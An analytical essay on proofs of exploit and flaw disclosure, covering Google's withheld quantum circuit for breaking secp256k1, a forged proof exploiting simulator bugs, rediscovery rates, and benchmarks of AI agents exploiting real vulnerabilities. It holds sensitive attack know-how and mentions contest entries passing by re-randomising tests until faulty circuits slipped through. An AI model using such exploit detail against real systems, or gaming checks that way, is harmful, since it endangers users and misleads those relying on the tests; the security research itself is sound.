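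These results also point to a factor that the stopping model leaves out, which is how much evidence people need before calling something a target. Caruso and colleagues distinguish this from how long people search before giving up, and their main result concerns the evidence. A searcher who doubts that a program has a serious flaw might dismiss its misbehavior as harmless, whereas someone who had read a proof would investigate. The analogy is loose, since looking at a picture for a few seconds is very different from studying code for months. The smaller studies also tended to find larger effects, which may mean that studies with weak results went unpublished.

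### A proof discloses most where people doubted most

The effect of knowing that an attack exists depends on what the searcher believed beforehand. The table uses the same r, V and c as before. The last column gives log₂(1/p), the standard measure of how surprising it is to learn that something with probability p is true.

| Prior belief p | Length of search without a proof | Chance of finding an existing flaw without a proof | Surprise in learning that it exists |
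|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | none | 0% | 6.6 bits |
| 0.2 | none | 0% | 2.3 bits |
| 0.3 | 5 weeks | 42% | 1.7 bits |
| 0.5 | 14 weeks | 75% | 1 bit |
| 0.8 | 28 weeks | 94% | 0.3 bits |
| 0.95 | 43 weeks | 99% | 0.07 bits |

Someone who was already 95% sure of the flaw learns almost nothing from being told that it exists, and she would very probably have found it anyway. Someone at p = 0.01 learns nearly a hundred times as much, measured in bits. But more bits don't always lead to more searching. Searchers at 0.01 and 0.2 behave identically, because neither would have started without a proof and both start with one. The proof leads to extra searching only if it moves a searcher from below the threshold q\* to above it.

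The relevant p is the probability that some attack satisfies the whole statement, including the predicate and the defences. For a program as buggy as FFmpeg, p is close to 1 if the predicate only requires a memory error. If the predicate requires control of the program counter on a fully protected system, p might be much lower. This predicate gives attackers less guidance, but the news that an attack satisfies it is more valuable to them. A prover who makes the warning more surprising to users also makes it more surprising to everyone else who reads it.

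An announcement without a proof would also disclose some of this information. Suppose a researcher says she has an attack, and people think she is four times as likely to say so if it is true as if it isn't. A reader who started at p = 0.2 (odds of 1 to 4) would move to p = 0.5 (even odds), which is enough to start a 14-week search. A proof would then make the reader certain. If the announcement comes from an organisation that everyone already trusts, it removes nearly all the doubt by itself, and a proof adds little.

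### When certainty isn't enough

The model assumes that anyone who keeps searching will eventually succeed, but the prover may have used a technique, a machine or inside knowledge that the searcher lacks. Suppose the searcher thinks there is a 30% chance that her methods are able to find the attack if it exists. At p = 0.5, the chance that there is an attack she can find is 15%, so she doesn't start. A proof raises this to 30% rather than to 100%. She now searches for about five weeks, then loses faith in her methods and gives up. Her overall chance of success is about one in eight. If she had thought her methods had a 20% chance or less of working, she wouldn't have started even after seeing a flawless proof.

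A search can also lose money even when the searcher knows that the flaw exists. If the flaw were worth only $15,000, each week of searching would bring in $1,500 on average and cost $2,000. Assuming a constant rate r is too optimistic, because people tend to try their best ideas first. As those run out, r falls, and a searcher may reasonably stop even though she is sure that the attack is there.

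Competition among people who read the same proof can also cut the search short. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) points out that a company in a research race may not notice it has fallen behind, because it can't see its competitor's breakthrough. Suppose five people with the same r, V and c read a proof, only the first to find the attack gets paid, and none of them can see how the others are doing. After t weeks, the chance that a given searcher's four rivals have all failed is e^(−0.4t), so her expected reward shrinks by that factor. After four weeks, it no longer covers her costs. If all five plan to stop then, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will have found the attack by that point. Otherwise, they all give up on an attack they know exists, whereas a single searcher would have continued.

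Song and Zhao find that competition can either shorten or lengthen the total time spent searching. In their example with high costs, two competing firms together search for less time than a single firm would, which lowers the chance of solving a solvable problem from 50% to about 44%. With low costs, the two firms together search for slightly longer than one firm would.

If a bounty goes only to the first person to report a flaw, a proof could discourage other bounty hunters from searching by showing them that someone is already ahead and can claim the money at any time. A criminal doesn't need to be first, since an attack that someone else already has will still work until the vendor fixes the flaw.

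## What happened when Google proved it had an attack and withheld it?

Unlike the earlier demonstrations, the proof Google published in March 2026 protected a real secret. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, nine researchers from Google and elsewhere reported a way to run a known attack on elliptic-curve cryptography with far fewer computing resources. This cryptography protects most cryptocurrencies and much web traffic. The researchers withheld the method but published the resources it would need, with a proof to support the figures. Two months later, a French researcher published his own version, which needed almost the same resources.

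### The attack and its price

In Bitcoin, a private key is a secret whole number k. The owner computes the public key P, a point on a curve called secp256k1, by adding together k copies of a fixed point G using the curve's rule for adding points. Computing P from k is easy, but no ordinary computer can recover k from P in a reasonable time. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could, so anyone with a large enough one could recover other people's private keys and take their money.

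Nobody has such a computer yet, so researchers estimate how large it would have to be, mostly by counting logical qubits and Toffoli gates. Logical qubits are the error-corrected units of a quantum computer's memory, each made of hundreds of physical qubits. Toffoli gates are operations that flip one bit if two others are both 1. They take a lot of resources on quantum hardware and account for most of the running time.

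Before Google's paper, the best designs kept either the number of qubits or the number of gates low, but not both. One needed about 1,100 logical qubits but more than 100 billion Toffoli gates. Another needed about 200 million gates but more than twice as many qubits. Google's team reported one version with 1,200 qubits and 90 million gates, and another with 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates.

Google estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run the attack in 18 to 23 minutes. An attacker could do half of the work in advance, so cracking a newly revealed key would take 9 to 12 minutes. Bitcoin takes about 10 minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief might be able to hijack a payment before it went through.

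Google's readers therefore already knew that an attack existed. The secret was how to make it so cheap.

### What Google proved

Most of the computation in Shor's algorithm is point addition, so the proof covers only a circuit for that step. The witness is the quantum circuit, which is the list of operations that a quantum computer performs. The statement is roughly that Google has a circuit with a certain fingerprint that adds points on secp256k1 correctly for all 9,024 test inputs and stays within certain limits. Google proved this for two circuits, one limited to 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and the other to 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million Toffoli gates.

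Readers can work out the cost of the whole attack from these limits. The attack has to process two 256-bit numbers, and it takes them 16 bits at a time, which makes 32 additions. Known shortcuts remove four of them. Each remaining addition also needs three lookups in a table of 2^16 precomputed points, and each lookup costs 2^16 Toffoli gates. For the circuit with fewer qubits, the total is

28 × (2,700,000 + 3 × 2^16) ≈ 81 million

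For the circuit with fewer gates, it is about 64 million. Google's headline figures of 90 million and 70 million leave some margin.

Simulating a quantum computer on an ordinary one usually takes far too long. Google avoided this problem by using only operations that an ordinary program can simulate efficiently, one input at a time. It wrote a simulator and ran it inside SP1, a tool for proving that a program ran correctly on a secret input. The simulator computes a hash of the secret circuit and uses it to generate the test inputs. It then runs the circuit on each input, counts the qubits and gates, and stops with an error if an answer is wrong or a count is over the limit.

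Because the tests are derived from the circuit, the prover can't pick inputs that a faulty circuit gets right. If a circuit is wrong on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests is at most 0.99^9024, or about 2^−130. The prover could change the circuit slightly to get new tests, but would need too many attempts for this to be feasible. A circuit with a much lower error rate can pass, but this matters little because Shor's algorithm still works if a few of the additions are wrong.

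The published hash also commits Google to one secret circuit. If Google ever releases the circuit, anyone can check that it is the one the proof was about. The proof doesn't cover the estimates of 500,000 physical qubits and 9 minutes, which depend on assumptions about future hardware.

### Why Google withheld the circuits

The same team had published its earlier improvements to attacks on RSA, another widely used cryptosystem, in full. Gidney found the more efficient point addition in mid-2025 and wanted to publish that too, but he met with pushback, and the proof was a compromise. He thinks quantum computers able to run the attack probably won't exist within years, but he puts the chance that they will above 10%. If they do arrive that soon, some companies won't have replaced their cryptography in time, and publishing the circuits might help attackers more than defenders.

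The paper argues that saying nothing would also have been dangerous. If people overestimate the resources the attack needs, they may put off moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Announcing the figures without evidence was risky too, because a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence, and an unsupported claim that someone can break it does damage even if it is false.

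Google also compares its decision to withhold the attack to the embargo in coordinated disclosure. Embargoes for ordinary software usually last a few months, but researchers often wait longer when a flaw is hard to fix, as this one is. Over 1.7 million bitcoins are locked by an old type of script that exposes them to the attack, and nobody can move the coins whose owners have lost their keys.

Babbush and Neven (2026) announced the result for Google in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*. They said they had engaged with the US government beforehand, and they urged other research teams to use the same disclosure method.

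The paper acknowledges that the statement leaks two facts about the attack. The circuit does ordinary arithmetic in reversible steps, which the quantum computer applies to many inputs at once, and the attack processes several bits at a time. The authors didn't expect either fact to surprise anyone, since every earlier quantum attack on elliptic curves had the first feature and all the recent ones had the second.

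The appendix also discloses the 16-bit window, the three lookups and the number of additions, and it mentions that the circuits clear temporary values by measuring them, a known trick that saves gates. According to the paper, details of this kind have been common to all papers on the subject since 2019.

### A forged proof

About two weeks after the announcement, Google's checking software accepted a proof of a false claim. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains how the company's researcher Keegan Ryan made it. In the proof, his circuit has 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, which would be far better than either of Google's circuits. His circuit actually used about 6 million Toffoli gates.

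Ryan exploited two bugs in Google's simulator. It didn't check the number that identifies each type of operation, and he found invalid numbers that made it perform a Toffoli gate without counting it. It also let an operation use the same qubit as both input and output. That let him reset a qubit to zero, which a reversible circuit can't do, and avoid most of the difficulty of designing one. The cryptography worked as intended, since the faulty simulator really had run and produced the reported figures.

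Google patched the simulator, and Trail of Bits says the scientific claims are unaffected. Ryan credits his discovery to Google's decision to publish the simulator with good documentation.

He also tried to guess what the hidden circuit does. Adding two points requires a division, which is the most expensive step in most published circuits. A common division method, Kaliski's, needs about 512 extra qubits to remain reversible. A circuit based on it couldn't stay within 1,175 qubits unless its designer had reduced that number. Someone who knew the field would have suspected the division step anyway, but the published limit also showed how much memory they had to save.

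### How Schrottenloher matched the circuits

On 1 June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, released designs for two circuits along with the code to build them. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, gives these costs for a single addition on secp256k1, leaving out the table lookups:

| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
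|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

His circuits need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and roughly 10% fewer gates. He also published versions that work for curves over any prime field, with about 50% more gates. Like Google's, his circuits occasionally fail, but they succeeded on 10,000 random inputs. His tests were less detailed than Google's because his simulator treats some standard pieces of arithmetic as single steps instead of running every gate.

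Schrottenloher's main saving is in the division, which the circuit carries out modulo a large prime p. Dividing by x requires the inverse of x, and the standard method for finding it is Euclid's algorithm, which starts with the pair (p, x) and repeatedly shrinks it. The usual version updates a second pair of numbers at the same time, so a quantum computer needs memory for both pairs at once. His circuit instead makes two passes. The first shrinks (p, x) and records each decision, and the second replays those decisions on a new pair.

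*Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the first pass with p = 13 and x = 5. If the second number is odd, the circuit puts the larger number second, swapping the pair if necessary, and subtracts the first number from it. Whether or not it has subtracted, the circuit then halves the second number. The table adds the replay, which starts from (0, 1) and works modulo 13, so half of 3 is (3 + 13)/2 = 8.

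| Round | Recorded decision | First pass | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (13, 5) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | swap, subtract, halve | (5, 4) | (1, 6) |
| 2 | halve | (5, 2) | (1, 3) |
| 3 | halve | (5, 1) | (1, 8) |
| 4 | swap, subtract, halve | (1, 2) | (8, 3) |
| 5 | halve | (1, 1) | (8, 8) |
| 6 | subtract, halve | (1, 0) | (8, 0) |

In every row, multiplying the replay numbers by 5 gives the first-pass numbers, modulo 13. The first pass ends with a 1, so the replay must end with the inverse of 5, which is 8 because 5 × 8 = 40 = 3 × 13 + 1. If the replay starts from (0, y) instead, it ends with y divided by 5, so the circuit doesn't need a separate multiplication.

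For n-bit numbers, Schrottenloher could fit the record of decisions into about 2.12n qubits, and the replay pair takes another 2n. His finished circuits use slightly more than that total, about 4.36n qubits for large n. Google had already announced that its whole attack needed about 4.5n qubits.

The idea of recording and replaying came from Google's team. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits* came out in October 2025, five months before the proof. It is about decoded quantum interferometry (DQI), a quantum algorithm for a problem involving polynomials. DQI also relies on Euclid's method, and the paper describes circuits that run the method in less memory. Schrottenloher credits his main idea to the team's work on DQI, though he had to adapt it from polynomials to whole numbers.

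Gidney writes that the team knew anyone could uncover the secret by reading its earlier papers, and that they didn't expect the proofs to survive the year. Quantum circuits with very different purposes use the same adders and multipliers, so improving one tends to improve the others. To keep the attack secret, the team would have had to withhold its work on DQI as well. The two leaks acknowledged in the paper would not have led a searcher to the technique, but she could tell from the authors' names whose earlier work to read.

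### The public contest

In late May, just before Schrottenloher's paper appeared, the company Eigen Labs launched an open contest to design the most efficient point-addition circuit for secp256k1. A circuit's score is its number of qubits multiplied by its average number of Toffoli gates, and lower is better. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 people took part in the first eight weeks and produced over 400 accepted improvements. Contestants used AI agents to suggest changes to a circuit, test them and keep the ones that helped.

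Google's paper made such a contest easier to run by explaining how to test a secret circuit automatically, with inputs derived from the circuit's hash. The organisers used the same method to check entries. A precise predicate lets readers verify a claim, but it also gives anyone searching for the attack a quick way to test guesses. This especially helps AI agents, which can try thousands of changes if a program can check which ones work.

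| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 2.99 billion |
| Contest's starting point | 2,715 | 3.96 million | 10.75 billion |
| Best entry by 26 July | 1,151 | 1.30 million | 1.50 billion |
| Best entry reported since | 1,321 | 0.95 million | 1.26 billion |
| Repaired version for the full attack | 1,419 | 1.36 million | 1.92 billion |

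The entries aren't directly comparable with Google's circuits. In the contest, one of the two points is ordinary data that the circuit's user knows in advance, whereas in the full attack the quantum computer has to select it from a table. Some entries also fail on a small share of inputs. Changing an irrelevant detail of a circuit produces new test inputs, so a contestant could keep making such changes to a faulty circuit until the tests happened to miss its failures. In 19 of 400 accepted entries, the main change was a search of this kind.

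The last row of the table is a fairer comparison. Long and colleagues adapted the contest's method to select the point from a table and repaired the failures they had targeted. They detected no errors when they tested the new circuit on 100,000 fresh inputs, and by their accounting it stays within Google's published limits. They don't claim to have formally beaten Google, because the two teams count costs differently and some valid inputs still exceed the circuit's built-in limits.

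Other contestants tried to use as few qubits as possible. They got down to 813, but this takes very many gates. A similar entry with 825 qubits needs 489 million Toffoli gates for one addition.

The contest scores are weaker evidence of independent rediscovery than they appear. Contestants used Kaliski's method to reduce the starting circuit from 2,715 qubits to about 2,002. They then reduced it to 1,168 with the record-and-replay method, which Schrottenloher had already published. His paper appeared only a few days into the contest, so we can't tell whether the contestants would have found the method without him.

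According to Coinlive, Sreeram Kannan, the EigenCloud founder who helped launch the contest, said that two students on his team had used AI agents to reproduce about 80% of Google's result in a weekend. Coinlive was repeating another outlet's report and doesn't explain what the 80% measures. The claim is unconfirmed, and Kannan has an interest in promoting the contest.

Quantum Zeitgeist reports a similar claim by a company called WarpSpeed, that its AI produced a contest circuit 2.5 times as efficient as Google's. This is plausible, since the best score in the table is about 2.4 times better than Google's. WarpSpeed also says its agents found gaps in the contest's checks.

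### Gidney's three objections

On the day Schrottenloher's paper appeared, Gidney congratulated him and gave three reasons to expect such proofs to fail even when the provers' earlier papers don't reveal the secret.

He first points to the Streisand effect, in which trying to hide something draws attention to it. Few people work on quantum computing, so he thinks wide publicity could easily increase the number working on a particular problem a hundredfold. He describes the contest as a direct consequence of the paper, and the turnout suggests he is right that the paper drew attention. But attention from outsiders doesn't explain Schrottenloher's success, because Schrottenloher was already an expert on this attack and had co-written the paper with the 1,100-qubit design.

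Gidney also argues that knowing a solution exists is sometimes enough to find it. Researchers already had good reason to expect improvements, because the estimated resources needed for quantum attacks had been falling for a decade. They learned from Google's figures that the qubit and gate counts could fall together, and by how much. A designer stuck at 2,000 qubits could tell that she was still missing a major idea.

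His third objection is that a proof reveals whom to threaten. Cryptographers jokingly call beating someone until they reveal a secret "rubber-hose cryptanalysis". Gidney says that if suitable quantum computers already existed, it would be idiotic to prove that you alone knew how to drastically reduce the resources the attack needs. This danger lasts until the secret is out, even if nobody is close to rediscovering it. An unsupported boast could also put someone in danger, but a proof makes the attacker certain that the victim knows the secret.

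Gidney enjoyed the experiment but decided that the benefits were negligible and the costs were many. "We should just publish openly," he concludes.

### What the proof achieved

By publishing a proof in March instead of the circuits, Google kept the circuits out of public view for two months. This probably prevented no thefts, since nobody had a machine that could run the circuits. The early rediscovery did little immediate harm for the same reason. A proof of an ordinary software exploit would be riskier, because attackers can use an exploit as soon as they find it.

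Babbush and Neven also wanted the proof to persuade people to switch to post-quantum cryptography. For that purpose, it doesn't matter much that the secret came out, because the warning had already been public for two months. Users of vulnerable cryptography can replace it without knowing how the circuit does division, as long as they know how urgent the job is.

It is harder to tell whether the warning worked. Google set its 2029 deadline for the switch before it published the proof, so the proof can't have caused that decision. But Google's researchers had known about the more efficient attack since 2025, and that knowledge may have influenced the date. Gidney calls the benefits negligible but doesn't discuss whether anyone else changed their plans.

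In *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, Ivezic (2026) argues that Schrottenloher gave security teams what they had needed from Google in March. Ivezic runs a consulting firm that helps organisations prepare for quantum computers. He calls this a move from "claimed but unverifiable" to "confirmed and reproducible". That is unfair to Google, because readers could verify its gate and qubit counts once Google had patched the simulator.

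Defenders do learn more from open circuits, though. Engineers can work out from a circuit how many of its Toffoli gates a machine could run at the same time, which affects how long an attack takes. They can't work this out from the number of gates alone. Open publication also let contestants build on Schrottenloher's work, and defenders now know that the attack may take considerably fewer resources than Google said. The same improvements would help an attacker with a quantum computer.

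Trail of Bits takes a position between Gidney's and Google's. It holds that a zero-knowledge proof can convey that a fix is important but can't replace eventually publishing the details, which defenders also use. Schrottenloher followed earlier practice and made his results reproducible, but left a full discussion of Google's reasons for another occasion.

Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, one of Google's co-authors, has since co-written both papers about the contest. In *ECDSA.Fail*, he and his colleagues say they report their results openly to support reproducible research and a timely switch to post-quantum cryptography. This doesn't necessarily mean he regrets the proof, because Schrottenloher's circuits were public by then and much less was left to protect.

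### Did the proof lead to the rediscovery?

Nobody published matching circuits in the five months between the DQI paper and Google's proof, but someone did two months after the proof. This could easily be a coincidence. If a match was equally likely at any time in the roughly eight months from October to June, the chance of it falling in the last two was about one in four.

Other groups were also working on the problem. A few days after Google's announcement, Han Luo and colleagues in China released a paper, with open code, on doing the division step in less memory. They almost certainly did not do that work in response to the proof. Ryan used a term from their paper to find the older memory-saving trick he needed for his forgery.

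Google's announcement clearly influenced Schrottenloher. He presents his circuits as a match for Google's and adopts the 16-bit window because his circuits need similar resources. He doesn't say in his paper when he started or whether he would have tried the same approach without the announcement.

Even if the announcement prompted him, he may not have needed the proof. Google's researchers had a strong record in this field, and many experts would probably have believed their figures without it. Trail of Bits later showed that the checking software accepted false proofs, but did not conclude that Google's figures were wrong.

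Two months is also only how long it took someone to publish a match. Schrottenloher, an academic, had every reason to announce his success, but a thief or an intelligence agency that found the same circuits in April would have kept quiet.

The case may also be a poor guide to ordinary software exploits. Google's secret was an improvement to a well-known algorithm, and the main idea behind the improvement was already in print. A software exploit usually depends on a particular mistake in a particular program, which the finder's earlier papers are unlikely to describe. The vendor can also release a fix before others find the mistake, but nobody can patch secp256k1.

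## How much do hints and bare announcements help others find software flaws?

People sometimes find the same software flaw independently, even when nobody has announced anything. Measuring an announcement's effect therefore requires a baseline, because only the finds beyond it are due to the announcement. Google's quantum circuits are a single, unusual case, so we can't estimate the baseline from them.

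### How often people rediscover flaws on their own

Two studies published in 2017 estimated how often someone else finds the same flaw, and they got very different answers. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 exploits that a private group had collected for flaws the vendors didn't know about. They estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of such flaws each year. Coordinated disclosure relies on nobody else finding the flaw before the vendor fixes it, and Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) still cite the RAND figure in *SoK* to explain why the practice has worked.

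In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in Firefox, Chrome, Android and OpenSSL. They concluded that 15% to 20% of such flaws are found independently by at least two people within a year.

Part of the gap probably exists because the teams counted different kinds of flaws. Someone who stockpiles exploits has good reason to prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find, while many researchers search the same Chrome and Android code for bounties.

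The two teams also detected second finders differently. Ablon and Bogart relied on flaws becoming public, so they missed anyone who found one and kept quiet. Herr and colleagues could count duplicate reports in the vendors' records, including private ones. But two people can report the same crash without either having a working attack, and few people report a flaw that the vendor has already fixed. Ablon and Bogart's RAND sample is the closer match for a proof of an exploit because it consisted of exploits.

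Annual rates can also mislead when the embargo lasts only a few months. If rediscoveries were spread evenly over the year, 5.7% a year would mean about 1.4% in 90 days, and 15% to 20% would mean 4% to 5%. In Herr and colleagues' Android data, however, 20% of flaws had a second finder within 90 days, and the share rose only to slightly above 21% by 120 days. One plausible reason is that both finders were reacting to the same new tool, feature or conference talk.

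The number of flaws in a program also affects how likely two teams are to find the same one. Schneier distinguishes between software in which flaws are sparse and software in which they are plentiful. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and two teams each find 50 of them at random. On average they will share 50 × 50 / 1,000 = 2.5 flaws, or 5% of what each team found. If both teams use tools that can detect only the same 200 flaws, the average rises to 50 × 50 / 200 = 12.5, or 25%.

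### Duplicates since AI systems began searching code

In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, complained about collisions of this kind in the project. He called its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were running the same AI tools on the same code and reporting the same bugs. He said bugs found this way are "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. In a longer excerpt on SoylentNews, he warns anyone who finds a bug with AI that "the chances are somebody else found it too."

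Willy Tarreau, another kernel maintainer, said in March that the list had gone from two or three reports a week to five to ten a day over two years, and that most of the recent ones were solid. That is at least a tenfold increase, but neither he nor Torvalds said what share were duplicates.

Some of the duplicates also aren't rediscoveries of a secret. Torvalds says the maintainers spend much of their time telling people that the bug was fixed a week or a month ago and pointing them to the public discussion. A report sent after the fix is out shows only that the reporter didn't check the latest code. The private list made the duplication worse, because reporters couldn't see what others had already sent.

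The kernel developers changed their rules anyway. Mynavi News' *Linus Torvalds氏、AIバグ報告でLinux運営が「管理不能」に* (2026) describes documentation that reserves the private list for urgent flaws that are easy to exploit on a large scale and give an attacker improper privileges on a correctly configured production system. Other bugs go through the public process. By December the rules had changed again. Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, reports that bugs found with AI now go through the public process without an embargo, on the grounds that others find them so quickly that secrecy only delays the fix.

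People often mention curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, in this context too, but its problem was mostly false reports. TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug hunters have ruined Linux security mailing list* links the end of curl's bounty programme in January 2026 to useless AI reports. Lbath and colleagues found that about 5% of curl's 2025 reports were real. False reports burden maintainers, but they aren't evidence that people keep finding the same real flaws. By October 2026 curl's maintainer was instead describing a high volume of high-quality reports.

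The company XBOW, which runs an AI system that hunts for bounties, has published figures that come closer to a rate of rediscovery. By June 2025, programmes on the bounty platform HackerOne had closed 886 of its reports and, as Lbath and colleagues note, judged 72% of them genuine. XBOW's own breakdown lists 208 as duplicates, about a third of the genuine ones. Somebody else, perhaps a person working without AI, had found each of these flaws first. Bounty programmes for websites attract many hunters, though, and presumably fewer would find a hidden flaw in a hardened browser.

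Two other projects found duplicates by accident. Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues (2026), in *Antiproof*, built a system that uses language models to write detectors for flaws and then tests whether it can exploit what they find. They scanned 50 widely used systems and chose 100 of the findings for manual review and disclosure. Three of the vulnerabilities they found later became public through entries in CVE, the standard catalogue of known flaws. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEC-bench Pro*, came across three real vulnerabilities in browser engines while building and running a test for AI agents, and one was a duplicate. These numbers are too small to estimate how often duplicates occur, and a finder can recognise a duplicate only if the other finder reports or publishes it.

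### Three finders in six weeks

In early August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif built working exploits for two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The flaws, which came to be known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take over a server. OpenAI and Wiz, a security company owned by Google, later found the flaws too, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which relays reporting by WIRED. Lbath and colleagues count three parties reporting the same PHP flaw within six weeks.

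Every version of PHP from the previous decade had at least one of these flaws. If a flaw stays hidden for ten years and then three teams find it in six weeks, its age was a poor guide to how much longer it would stay hidden. A model that assumes a constant rate of rediscovery, like the stopping model earlier, would badly underestimate the risk just after a new generation of tools arrives.

AI probably doesn't explain all of it. Some people had identified parts of the problem in 2024 and judged them too complex to exploit. The consultant Daniel Card, quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, says a human at Calif decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004. Outsiders also can't easily confirm that all three finds were independent, since Calif had worked partly with AI tools under an OpenAI programme.

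PHP also fits a broader pattern in the public records. Lbath and colleagues counted severe bugs that were at least ten years old, in the limited set of software for which they could date the faulty code. From July to October 2026, people reported such bugs at 6 to 11 times the monthly rate of 2025.

Many more people are finding flaws as well. In the first ten months of 2026, 10,326 distinct finders received credit in CVE records, up from 3,987 a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to people who had never received one. If every finder had the same small chance of finding a particular hidden flaw, 2.6 times as many finders would raise RAND's figure from 5.7% a year to about 14%.

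That calculation is only a rough guide. The records that name a finder also doubled, so the new finders may have spread out over more flaws and collided less often, though they would collide more if they all bought the same AI tools. Vendors haven't shortened the period in which a collision can happen. In a sample of reports handled by the Zero Day Initiative, which passes flaws on to vendors, the median wait for a fix has been between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016.

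### An experiment with graded hints

The rates so far describe searchers who had no hint. Researchers can measure how much a hint helps by setting AI agents to work on flaws that are already public and varying how much the agents know. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) did this with 40 flaws in 25 real software projects. Companies had paid bounties of $10 to $30,485 for these flaws. The agents always had the source code and, where relevant, a running copy of the program.

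One of the flaws was in Lunary, a platform for developers of AI software. Any user could delete another organisation's project, because the code didn't check who owned it. The four levels of information looked like this:

| Level | What the agent learned about the Lunary flaw |
|---|---|
| No information | Nothing |
| Class of weakness | "Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key" |
| Class and title | Also the title of the bounty report, "idor bug to delete any org project in lunary-ai/lunary" |
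| Full report | Also the location in the code, the steps to reproduce the attack, and a test for success |

("Idor" stands for insecure direct object reference, in which a user gains access to someone else's data by supplying its identifier.)

Each agent had up to three attempts at each task. These are the success rates at the two ends of the scale:

| Agent | No information | Full report |
|---|---|---|
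| Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% |
| Codex CLI with o3-high | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% |
| Custom agent with o3-high | 0% | 37.5% |
| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 0% | 55.0% |
| Custom agent with Gemini 2.5 | 2.5% | 40.0% |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 | 5.0% | 67.5% |
| Custom agent with DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% |

Together, the eight agents succeeded in 13 of 320 tasks without information and in 150 of 320 with the full report. The full report also cut the cost of running the attempts by a factor of about two to nine.

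The agents' success increased with the amount of information they had. Zhang and colleagues report that the agents' successful finds were worth $9,700 in bounties without information and $18,705 when they were told only the class of weakness. This suggests that even a short hint helps considerably, although a few large bounties can greatly affect such totals.

Zhang and colleagues point out that there are fewer than 1,000 catalogued classes of weakness, so an agent that isn't told the class could try each one in turn. A hint that names the class therefore saves at most the cost of those extra attempts, which falls as AI gets cheaper. The location of the faulty code is much harder to guess this way, particularly in a large program.

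### Which hint is most like a proof's statement?

The statement of a proof of exploit is usually closest to a hint that names the class of weakness. A Cheesecloth statement that specifies a memory error gives a searcher roughly that much. Green and colleagues' smart-lock statements left out the class of weakness but disclosed the entry point and the number of steps.

The title of the Lunary report describes what the attacker achieves, as a predicate about effects would, but it also describes the kind of mistake in the code. These two details nearly give the attack away. Given just the vulnerability class and the title, the custom agent using Claude 3.7 logged in as one user, looked up another user's project and deleted it. A predicate that specified the deletion of another organisation's project would help a searcher about as much. A proof that the attacker can run code on the server would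 leave the searcher with far more to work out.

A reader of the statement also has an exact test for success, which Zhang and colleagues gave their agents only with the full report. The contest over Google's circuits showed that such a test is valuable to anyone who can try thousands of ideas automatically. None of BountyBench's four levels combines a vague hint with an exact test, so the benchmark can't give a success rate for readers of a proof.

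CyberGym, a larger benchmark with 1,507 flaws in open-source software, also has four levels. At the lowest, the agent gets only the vulnerable code and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The next level adds a text description, the third adds a record of what the program was doing when it crashed, and the highest adds the patch. When its designers compared the levels in 2025, an agent triggered only 3.5% of the flaws from the code alone and did better with more information.

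A proof's statement falls between the two lowest CyberGym levels. Lee and colleagues object that CyberGym's descriptions can name the vulnerable function, which even a careless prover would be unlikely to disclose. They also point out that the agents mostly feed data to a small test program with a single entry point. The agents therefore don't have to find a route into a full-sized application, though a statement that specifies the attacker's input also spares a searcher some of that work.

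### The same hint helps some searchers far more than others

The models in the BountyBench table date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones are much stronger. Lee and colleagues tested several newer models on SEC-bench Pro, which has 344 flaws in harder targets. Of these, 103 are in V8 and 104 in SpiderMonkey, the parts of Chrome and Firefox that run JavaScript, and 137 are in the Linux kernel. Each task gives the agent instructions for triggering a particular bug, and the agent has to write an input that does so. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 58% of the tasks. GLM-5, a model that anyone can download, solved 13, or about 4%.

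The same hint may therefore be nearly useless to one reader but enough for another who has a better model. The difference between models may not last. Lbath and colleagues estimate that downloadable models reach the security scores of the best closed ones after about eight months. They cite a comparison by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview.

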